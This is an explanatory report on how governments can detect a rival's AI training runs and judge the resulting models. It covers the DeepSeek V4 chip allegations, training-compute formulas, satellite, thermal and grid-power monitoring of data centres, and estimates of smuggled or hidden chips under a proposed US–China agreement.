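# Detecting a rival's AI training runs and judging what the trained model can do

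## Two questions about a rival's AI programme

Governments that compete over artificial intelligence (AI) want to know whether a rival has trained a large AI model and what that model can do. They use the answers for export controls and military planning, and a treaty limiting AI would depend on them. The two questions require different evidence, and a government can know a good deal about one and almost nothing about the other. An American statement of February 2026 about the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 is an example.

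On 23 February, two months before the Hangzhou AI company DeepSeek released V4, a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its coming model on Blackwells, the most advanced AI chips made by the American firm Nvidia. US export controls bar shipments of Blackwells to China. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports that the official said the chips were probably clustered at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, and that Washington expected the company to remove technical indicators that might reveal them. The official also thought that the model had relied on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) from leading American models. Reuters' *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say* (2026) later identified the model as V4 and reported that DeepSeek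 planned to credit chips from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei.

The official declined to say how the US government had obtained the information or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, and did not give the number of chips or the dates of the training. Nvidia declined to comment. The Commerce Department and DeepSeek did not respond, and the Chinese embassy in Washington objected in general terms to politicising trade and technology.

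Some of the missing detail had appeared in the press two months earlier. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* put the number of Blackwells at several thousand. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarised the alleged route: buyers installed the chips in data centres in countries that permitted the sale, waited for the server makers' inspections, then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. According to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), Nvidia answered that it had seen no evidence of such smuggling and that the story seemed "far-fetched". The press report and the official's statement agree, but both rest on unnamed sources and may not be independent.

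All of this concerned chips and a location. A judgement of V4's abilities based on measurement came only on 1 May, a week after DeepSeek had published the model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reported then that V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models.

### How a model is made

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights start at random values, and a training run is the computation that uses data to adjust them. Training a leading model occupies thousands of specialised chips, wired together in one or more data centres, for weeks or months.

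The first and broadest stage is pretraining. The model receives text cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the software adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro, the larger version of its V4 model, on 33 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

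Post-training then shapes what the pretrained model does well. For V4, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for several fields, including mathematics, coding and work as an agent. Each specialist learned from selected examples and then from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. DeepSeek then trained one unified model to match the specialists.

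Training produces a file of weights. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. A copy fits on a hard disk, so the model can leave its training site without any visible sign. DeepSeek's V4 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights. Running a finished model also takes computation, known as inference compute, and using more of it often produces better answers. *DeepSeek-V4* reports its strongest results for the mode in which the model reasons longest before answering. A model's capability, meaning what it can accomplish when set up and directed well, therefore depends partly on decisions made after training.

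### Two formulas for training compute

Analysts measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it took. One operation is a FLOP. There are two ways to work out the total, and they start from different facts. If the developer has disclosed the model's size and the amount of data, the usual approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

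The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but it is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which activates only some of its parameters for any given token, in this case 49 billion. Only the active parameters belong in the formula, which gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total by mistake would give a figure 33 times too high. The formula leaves out post-training and any failed runs. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) relays a Chinese press report that DeepSeek suffered a serious training failure in mid-2025, and the published figures for V4 do not include any computation lost in that failure.

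The other formula starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform per second. It depends on the precision of the arithmetic, and many AI chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. They fall short of the peak because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total processing performance. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. At 35% utilisation over 75 days, one H100 performs about 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP, and V4-Pro's pretraining would have needed roughly 4,300 H100s.

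The research group Unemployment Labs ran the calculation for Blackwells, which are faster, in its November 2026 report *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. It took the compute from the parameter formula and divided it by the compute one chip would deliver in a run of two to three months, again at 35% utilisation. The best estimate for V4-Pro was 2,000 to 2,500 chips, within a full range of 750 to 6,000. The same method gave 2,000 to 2,500 chips for the earlier DeepSeek-V3, which is a good match for the 2,048 DeepSeek had disclosed, but this is only one case.

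This eightfold range is for a model whose size and data the developer had published. An outside observer of a secret run has only the hardware formula and must guess two of its terms. Suppose the observer knows the exact number and type of chips, but knows only that the run lasted one to four months at 25% to 45% utilisation. The highest estimate of training compute is then about seven times the lowest.

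### From a building to a military judgement

An analyst who starts with a building has to establish six things in turn to draw a conclusion about military power. V4 is unusual because each of the six has some public evidence, or at least a public claim, to support it.

1. A site exists. The official pointed to a data centre in Inner Mongolia.
2. The site holds a certain number of chips of a certain kind. The official named the kind, and the number came from the press.
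3. The chips carried out a training run, as opposed to running finished models for customers. The official asserted this and offered no evidence for it.
4. The run used a certain amount of compute. For V4 the figure follows from numbers that DeepSeek published on release.
5. The resulting model has certain capabilities. CAISI tested them once it had the weights.
6. Those capabilities matter militarily. Nellis (2026), in *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, reported a claim by the chairman of the US House committee on China that the Chinese military had used earlier DeepSeek models. Use by an army does not establish that the models gave it any advantage.

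Each step adds doubt. An analyst who is 90% sure of the site, and 90% sure of each of the next three steps given the ones before, can be only about 66% sure of all four (0.9^4).

Physical evidence is strongest at the start of the chain, because data centres are large and consume a great deal of electricity. A state can often find the site and put an upper limit on the number of chips inside. It may also be able to detect a training run from patterns of power use and network traffic, though this is harder. The hardware formula then gives a ceiling on the compute, based on the number of chips, their peak speed and how long they ran. Physical evidence cannot show how capable the trained model is, because two models trained with the same number of operations on the same chips can differ in ability, and heat and power draw would not show which was better.

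An analyst who infers a model's capability from its training compute has to rely on the general tendency of larger runs to produce more capable models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI. Its account of verification methods, *Summary*, treats where chips are, how they are used and what the resulting models can do as separate matters. It calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for capability.

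Attributing a training run is also difficult, because locating a data centre by satellite does not identify the developer who trained a model there. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in data centres in Southeast Asia. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by China Money Network, said that Nvidia chips could be in Malaysia in full compliance with US rules while a customer in Shenzhen logs in.

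An analyst can sometimes skip the early steps. CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 without needing to know where DeepSeek had trained it, or on what, because the weights were public. This is not possible with models that developers keep secret, which are presumably the ones a government would worry about most.

### Detecting an event and estimating a quantity

Some steps in the chain answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a training run took place, and others estimate a quantity, such as how much compute the run used. An analyst can get the first kind wrong by missing a run that happened or reporting one that did not. For the second kind, the analyst can offer only a best estimate and a range around it. The official's statement about V4, that DeepSeek had used Blackwells, was a detection. If it were true and the chips were in China, it would be enough to show a breach of a ban on shipping any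 Blackwells to China, but not of a rule that allowed DeepSeek some number of them.

A numerical limit makes the problem even harder when the true value is close to it. Suppose an agreement capped training runs at 10^25 FLOP. V4-Pro's pretraining, at 9.7 × 10^24, would be 3% below the cap, but post-training might push the total above it. An inspector with DeepSeek's own records could determine whether the run complied, but an outside observer whose estimate was uncertain by even a factor of two could not. The same observer could be confident that a run of 10^27 FLOP exceeded the cap.

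### National technical means and access that a rival grants

In arms control, national technical means are a state's own intelligence tools, such as satellites, for checking compliance without the other side's help. The phrase entered treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1972. A state can use these tools whether or not the rival agrees, but the rival may build or act in ways that defeat them. Other governments are also harder to persuade when a government keeps its methods secret, as the US official did in February 2026, because they have to take its word.

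A state can learn much more if its rival grants access. The methods MIRI lists include having inspectors count chips and install cameras, logging what the chips do, and re-running a sample of that work on hardware both parties trust. States might also test each other's models under agreed conditions, although MIRI judges that the science of such tests is still at an early stage. All of these methods need the rival's consent and expose some of its secrets. Access can also improve later monitoring from outside, because verifiers who are allowed to study a data centre's sample workloads for a while can learn which patterns of power draw and network activity are innocuous.

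Published models are another source of evidence, and V4 provided evidence that the official had not. Its release alone did not show which chips DeepSeek had used. *DeepSeek-V4* describes software that the company had validated on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, and ChinaTalk assumed at the time that DeepSeek was still using Hopper, Nvidia's previous generation. Unemployment Labs looked for the answer in the model's weights.

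*What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) explains the method for non-specialists. The method depends on the random values that weights have before training. A chip generates these values using many parallel workers, and the number of workers depends on how many processor cores the chip has. The same seed therefore produces a different arrangement of values on a Hopper chip with 132 cores than on a Blackwell chip with 148 or 152. Training overwrites most of this arrangement, but a few weights barely change, such as those for words that never appeared in the training data.

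Both versions of V4 matched the pattern that Blackwell chips produce. For 24 other models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, the method gave the right answer every time. Specially configured AMD chips could produce the same pattern, but Unemployment Labs excluded that explanation for the smaller version, V4-Flash, and considers it very unlikely for V4-Pro. The match is strong evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwells when it created the starting weights. It is weaker evidence that DeepSeek trained on them, since a company could create the weights on one system and train on another. It is not evidence about whether the chips were in Inner Mongolia, because DeepSeek could have rented them in another country.

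## Satellite images, heat and electricity use

Researchers with no access to secret intelligence can find many of the world's large AI data centres and estimate how many chips they hold. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, publishes a database of these sites, with estimates of their power, computing capacity and cost. Its method depends on the heat the sites produce. AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which even a secretive operator has to remove from the building.

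Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains why AI data centres are hard to hide. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips is a little over two metres tall, takes up about half a square metre of floor and draws more than 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air conditioning cannot remove heat that concentrated, so liquid carries it away from the chips. Large outdoor machines that satellites can photograph then release the heat, either by evaporating water in cooling towers or by blowing air over refrigerant coils in air-cooled chillers.

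### Finding the site

Most searches for data centres begin with a written source. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media posts among its leads. If a lead names only a county, the analysts search satellite images of the area. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large patch of freshly cleared land there with buildings on it. They confirmed that the site was Amazon's by comparing the buildings with those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

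Analysts can distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by its combination of cooling units outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are sharp enough to show land clearing and new roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

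In the United States, operators normally need an air quality permit for their backup generators, which burn diesel and pollute the air. The permit gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Companies often size their generators to power the whole site at its peak, but Epoch AI finds that the largest AI sites are increasingly exceptions. Permit applications may also contain blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

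### From fans to chips

Epoch AI built a statistical model from the specifications of several hundred cooling products. It uses a unit's type, floor area, and the number and size of its fans to predict how much heat the unit can remove. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure implied by the water flow in a permit document.

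Two formulas then lead from cooling to chips:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside those servers. Epoch AI assumes that a whole facility draws 1.2 times its IT power if it belongs to one of the largest cloud companies, and 1.4 times if it belongs to another company.

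The second formula requires the type of chip, which satellite images cannot show. Unless a company has disclosed it, Epoch AI infers the type from the site's owner, the date it opened and the chips the owner was buying about three months earlier. A wrong inference can distort the estimate more than miscounting the fans. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with 170 MW of IT power and, assuming it holds Huawei's own Ascend chips, 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's database lists OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, which runs Nvidia chips, at 824 MW and about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. That is 2.6 times as much computing capacity per megawatt. If the Horinger buildings held chips as efficient as those in Abilene, the same cooling towers would serve about 210,000 H100-equivalents. This uncertainty matters for Chinese sites because Chinese developers have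 allegedly obtained smuggled Blackwells.

Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI has seen smaller errors in practice. Its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, and they were between 77% and 118% of the comparison figure in cases where it had only some other figure. It expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. However, the analysts tuned the model partly on these same comparison figures, so errors at an unfamiliar site could be larger.

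Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. When the analysts mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model returned 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The analysts compare several sources where possible. For each building at Abilene, they had six estimates of total power, from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

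Epoch AI's database covered 13 American sites in November 2025, with about 15% of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By 3 December 2026 it covered 96 sites, which Epoch AI estimated held 46% of deployed capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Even at the top of that interval, about a fifth of the world's AI computing capacity would be missing from the database. Much of this is presumably in smaller sites that nobody has tried to hide.

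### Checking what companies announce

Satellite images can also help test an operator's account of a site. The Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit that also uses satellite images to study nuclear facilities, examined two sites in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The study shows what a trained analyst can and cannot learn from the images, but it is not an independent check of Epoch AI's method because its author had worked on Epoch AI's database.

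One site was a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before showed disturbed soil inside a marked perimeter. On 21 April 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April showed that builders had not finished laying the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company first promised that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved completion of the initial phase to December 2026, a date that fits the images far better.

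The other site was Colossus, the data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI trains its models. The local utility had published the capacity of one new substation, 150 MW. The analyst saw another of similar size in the images and inferred that it had about the same capacity. A utility announcement broadly confirmed this. Epoch AI's count of the cooling equipment put the site at roughly 200 to 500 MW. That range includes the published figure of 300 MW, but it is too wide to show whether the site complied with a limit of, say, 400 MW.

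Overhead pictures exposed a breach of a rule on gas turbines at Colossus. Local authorities had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35. After complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones. A satellite image from October 2025 showed 12, below the 15 permanent turbines xAI was allowed by then. The Federation of American Scientists notes that satellites could have provided the original count too. Overhead pictures worked here because the permit limited large objects that stood outdoors.

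The study found ordinary satellite images much better for following construction than operations. A building site changes over weeks, while a finished data centre looks much the same from one month to the next. Images taken before the roof goes on may also show how many rows of racks the hall will hold. According to the study, an analyst probably could not reliably pick out a large data centre without already having some idea where to look.

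### Heat from a working site

Thermal images record infrared radiation, and warm equipment stands out in them by day or night. They can show whether a finished site is running and which parts are in use. In January 2026 the satellite company SatVu released a thermal image of a large bitcoin-mining campus in Rockdale, Texas, at a resolution of 3.5 metres. SatVu said that heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards showed which sections of the campus were active and which were dormant (Lagonsin, 2026, *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*). The company also said that repeated images could track changes in use, and it hopes eventually to offer up to 20 passes a day.

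These are a vendor's descriptions of its own product, but the basic claim is plausible, since an electrical transformer under load is warmer than an idle one. Thermal images cannot show what the computers are doing, because Bitcoin miners and AI chips that draw the same power give off the same heat.

Analysts can sometimes tell from ordinary satellite images that a site is running. At Horinger, Epoch AI judged one building operational in June 2025 because coloured smears appeared on some of its cooling fans. Many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a moving blade appears in a different position in each colour. In March 2026, condensed water vapour above the building's cooling towers suggested that it was still operating. A second building had cooling towers but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it. By May, the second building's fans were turning and cars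 were parked in front.

Knowing that a site is running matters because it may not be using all its capacity. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre's average power draw is typically 60% to 80% of its capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. A site may also have room and cooling for chips that have not arrived.

### Power swings on the grid

A training run can produce a detectable pattern in the power a site draws from the grid. Thousands of chips each process a share of a batch of data, then exchange results before the software adjusts the model's weights. The chips draw close to full power while they calculate and much less while they wait to exchange results. Because they do this at the same time, the whole site's power demand rises and falls.

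*Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) describes the power demand from AI training as a square wave of tens of megawatts that repeats between once every 20 seconds and once a second (0.05 to 1 hertz). In one of the paper's load profiles, demand alternates between 50% and 100% of the site's rated load every second. According to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), the wave's frequency is the reciprocal of the time one training step takes, so a step of 2.5 seconds would produce a wave of 0.4 hertz.

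Dominion, the main utility in the data-centre district of northern Virginia, has recorded a cycle at about that frequency. Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026) report in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* that engineers first took it for a grid stability problem, but a year of measurements showed that it came from data-centre workloads.

Larger jumps occur when many chips start or stop together. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) reports jumps of tens to hundreds of megawatts per second when a job starts, pauses to save a copy of the model, or recovers from a fault. Krajacic and colleagues explain that running finished models for customers tends to produce smaller swings because fewer servers work in step. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) also treats this use as intermittent and small in scale. A strong, regular swing is therefore some evidence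 of training, though distinguishing training from every other heavy use of the same chips is harder.

Oscillations can have causes other than computing. Dominion also recorded one at 14.7 hertz that lasted about two hours, and the data centre's owner confirmed that the input stage of its backup power units caused it. Cheerla and Yogarathnam warn that a drop in computing and a switch to backup power can look the same in measurements taken where a site joins the grid.

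Operators may also weaken the signal for commercial reasons, to meet a utility's limits on swings in demand. Southern Company, another American utility, caps the amplitude of such swings at 10 MW for frequencies between 0.1 and 5 hertz. A 130 MW site that alternates between 65 and 130 MW, spending half of each cycle at each level, produces a square wave. This contains a smooth wave of the same frequency with an amplitude of 4/π times half the swing, or about 41 MW. The operator would have to smooth the site's demand, for instance with batteries, which would hide much of the training pattern.

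A foreign government is also at a disadvantage because the local utility has the best measurements. Lower-frequency oscillations can spread across an entire interconnected grid, so a sensor far from the site might register them. But the engineers who study these oscillations usually know where the data centres are and want to protect the grid from them. An intelligence agency would have to trace a faint oscillation to an unknown site, on a grid that may have dozens of data centres.

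### From megawatts to training compute

Suppose an analyst has estimated a site's IT power at 130 MW and believes its chips are Nvidia H100s. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the servers and network around it need power too. Epoch AI's general multiplier of 1.74 for these two overheads would give about 1.2 kilowatts per chip, or 107,000 chips. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, put the total for 100,000 H100s at about 150 MW, which would mean 87,000 chips at 130 MW. A round figure of 100,000 is reasonable.

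By the hardware formula, at 40% utilisation for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) the site could perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

Other plausible values for the utilisation and the length of the run give a range of 1.6 to 5.2 × 10^26:

| Utilisation | 60 days | 90 days | 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.6 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| 40% | 2.1 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^26 |
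| 50% | 2.6 × 10^26 | 3.9 × 10^26 | 5.2 × 10^26 |

As a rough check, Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 100,000 H100-equivalents and about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, near the top of the table.

The table assumes that the power estimate is right. An error of a factor of 1.4 in either direction would widen the range to between 1.1 and 7.3 × 10^26. It also assumes 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI believes that most leading developers now train with 8-bit numbers, which at the same utilisation would double every figure. (For the same reason, Epoch AI uses 8-bit speeds to calculate its H100-equivalents.)

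More importantly, each figure is an upper limit, which the developer reaches only by using the whole site for one run for the whole period. If the developer uses half the chips to answer customers' questions, the limit falls by half. The developer might also divide the site among many experiments. With 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, the site could repeat the pretraining of DeepSeek's V4-Pro about 32 times in 90 days, and an observer outside the building might find it hard to tell those 32 runs from one very large run. The limit also applies only to a single site, and a developer can spread a training run over several.

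### What outside observers miss

Small sites are the most common gap in this kind of monitoring. Epoch AI acknowledges that data centres below 100 MW, which attract less press and have a smaller footprint, could together hold a significant share of computing capacity. Some occupy existing commercial or industrial buildings. Large sites can also lack visible clues. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of its own Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power.

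A government that wanted to hide a site could build it on the seabed, where heat is hard to detect. Teague and colleagues estimated how much such a site would warm the surface by dividing its heat by the volume of water that carries it away each second. Most coastal currents run faster than 0.17 metres per second, and at those speeds even a compact 200 MW cluster would warm the surface by less than 0.3°C, which is within natural variation. Building the site secretly would be difficult because only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and satellites can track them. Repairs would also be difficult, and large training runs need constant attention. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips.

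They conclude that a government would find it easier to put the chips in a mine, an excavated cavity or what looked like an ordinary factory than under the sea. The underground site would have its own power supply, and its construction would pass for mining. Any of these sites would still give off heat somewhere, and might be easier to find once running than one under the sea. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect tracking the chips themselves to be more reliable than searching for secret buildings.

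A data centre that runs on its own gas turbines need not appear in a utility's records. The turbines are visible from above, as they were in Memphis, but they may not be next to the building. For its second Memphis site, xAI installed turbines across the state border in Mississippi, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

The user of a site may also be unknown, because AI companies often rent capacity from cloud providers under secret contracts. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a 221 MW site in Inner Mongolia whose chips are "possibly owned and used by ByteDance". Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* names Google as the owner of the chips at an American site, but lists Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, only as a speculative user.

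For its Omaha entry, Epoch AI had regulatory filings as well as satellite images and its cooling model. For its VNET entry, it had only the images, the cooling model and assumptions about which chips were available. Chinese substations are also often inside buildings, where satellites can't see them. The lack of permits matters most for forecasts, because permits are among the best evidence of what a company intends to build. At Horinger, Epoch AI had a local government notice that one building had passed a completion filing in September 2026, and it assumed that installing the servers would take three more months. Another building had a reported capacity of 100,000 chips. Epoch AI had no figure for how much of that capacity Huawei would fill, so it applied the reported occupancy rate for the surrounding development zone, about 76%.

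## Chip counts and hidden data centres

Governments have a second way to estimate a rival's computing capacity, and it does not require finding every building. It starts with the number of AI chips that manufacturers have made. The analyst subtracts the chips that have worn out and the chips already located, and treats the remainder as the most that anyone could be hiding:

possible hidden chips = chips made − chips worn out or destroyed − chips located

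Counting AI chips is practical because only a few companies design them and only a few factories can make them. An estimate for a single country starts with the number of chips it has made, bought or smuggled in.

### How much of the stock analysts have located

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiles public data on just over 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. Each had at least 1% of the performance of the world's most powerful AI supercomputer at the time it started operating. The main sources were company announcements, a ranking of supercomputers and a database of notable AI models. The paper concludes, based on estimates of chip production and sales, that the dataset covered 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025.

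Subtracting the dataset's capacity from the total would therefore have left 80% to 90% unaccounted for. Most of this was presumably unlisted rather than hidden. Google, for example, keeps its own AI chips for internal use and publishes little about where it installs them. The dataset covered the most relevant systems better, including about half of those used in the 25 largest known training runs. Epoch AI's newer database covers 46%, but even that would leave far too much unaccounted for to set a useful limit on what a rival could hide.

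### Counting smuggled chips

The starting figure is also uncertain, particularly for China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total computing capacity and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI's figure combines two estimates of diverted chips. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted from legitimate supply chains. Some of those allegations may be false, but Epoch AI assumes that only about a quarter of all diversion has come to light, and its adjusted estimate is about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells, with an allowance for buyers who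 bypass the dealers, and gives about 700,000.

Investigators were able to compare one company's chip imports with the chips catalogued at its sites. Megaspeed, a cloud provider based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would amount to roughly 111,000 H100-equivalents. The gap does not show where they went, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none reached China.

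Trade records show only a small part of the traffic in restricted chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. By comparison, a single American indictment alleges the diversion of $2.5 billion in servers. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because it had only six months of government records and counted only chips the documents named.

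American authorities have also hidden location trackers in the packaging or servers of some shipments, according to The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments*. Trackers can show directly where shipments end up, but resellers in China reportedly search for them. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop more ways to monitor a rival's computing capacity without its cooperation.

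Analysts can also check the total against demand. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count every chip China has obtained, while a companion article estimates the number from the computation needed to train and serve Chinese models. A large mismatch would suggest an error in one of the estimates. However, the demand estimate would miss chips reserved for a secret model with no outside users.

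Small errors in these totals matter because the number of unlocated chips is the difference between two large numbers. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which China had about 2 million. If an analyst had located 98% of the world's chips, 440,000 would remain. But a 5% error in the estimate of chips made would amount to 1.1 million, so the analyst could not tell whether the hidden stock was zero or 1.5 million, three quarters of China's stock.

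### The AI Futures Project's estimate

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The group's *AI 2040* calls the proposal Plan A and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Plan A relies on an agreement between the United States and China to control AI development, and its Covert Project Supplement estimates in unusual detail how many chips a cheating government could keep outside the agreement.

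Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, summarises the method. Investigators would find most existing chips in enormous data centres and trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The project estimates that investigators could locate 98.5% of existing chips this way. Auditors in the chip factories would make sure new chips went only to licensed customers. The two governments would then move the chips to data centres each could inspect.

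This estimate assumes a future agreement that gives access to company records and factories. An intelligence agency working alone could expect to find fewer chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, give a similar figure of about 99%, but it is for the share of AI computing capacity in large data centres that governments could declare. A government could still leave one of those data centres off its declaration.

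The supplement also gives an 80% confidence interval for deliberate cheating. If China started diverting chips a year before the agreement and the United States enforced its side competently, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without the Americans getting unambiguous evidence. The 1.5% in Alexander's summary is therefore close to the pessimistic end of that range.

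This figure is a share of the world's chips, not China's. At the end of 2025, 1.5% of the world's stock would have been about 330,000 H100-equivalents, or a sixth of what China had. Alexander also makes the much stronger claim that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under inspection.

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, roughly nine times the stock at the end of 2025. The table uses that figure to convert between percentages and chips. The conversions are approximate because the agreement takes full effect about a year later, when the stock would be larger.

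| Quantity | Share of world stock | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips not located | 1.5% | 3 million |
| Chips China could divert (80% interval) | 0.1% to 1.4% | 200,000 to 2.8 million |
| Median estimate of chips diverted, before any later discovery | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| Covert project in the scenario's cheating branch | 0.25% | 500,000 |

A covert project of 500,000 H100-equivalents would be tiny compared with legal ones, but very large by 2026 standards. With chips as efficient as those at OpenAI's site in Abilene, it would draw about 400 MW. In a year at 40% utilisation, it could perform about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, more than 12 times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4.

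### Whether a covert project would matter

The AI Futures Project argues that a covert project would progress slowly because computing capacity drives AI research. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would be used for AI research and development, 200 times as many as the covert project had. According to Alexander, a government that hid 1.5% of the stock would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from it.

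One reader asked the authors why this would take more than ten years when, without the agreement, the leading companies would have been about a year from superintelligence. The agreement would also make nearly all new research public, so the covert team could use it. The authors replied that this was one reason they wanted progress to come mainly from more chips, which a covert project could not copy, rather than from better algorithms. Their estimate therefore depends on whether regulators can slow algorithmic research.

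Several critics doubted that they could. One argued that researchers would probably discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Alexander accepts that once university-grade computers can train a dangerous model, no agreement between distrustful governments can work, because anyone could hide a few such computers. He expects this to take decades. If it happens sooner, locating 98.5% of the chips would give little protection.

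The AI Futures Project gives no single probability that a covert project would be discovered. It considers discovery "very likely" for a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, but is more confident about what better technology, including reliable lie detectors, could achieve by 2040. Its cheating branch deliberately assumes that inspectors can catch the project only while it is diverting chips. The team members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing and remain substantially uncertain.

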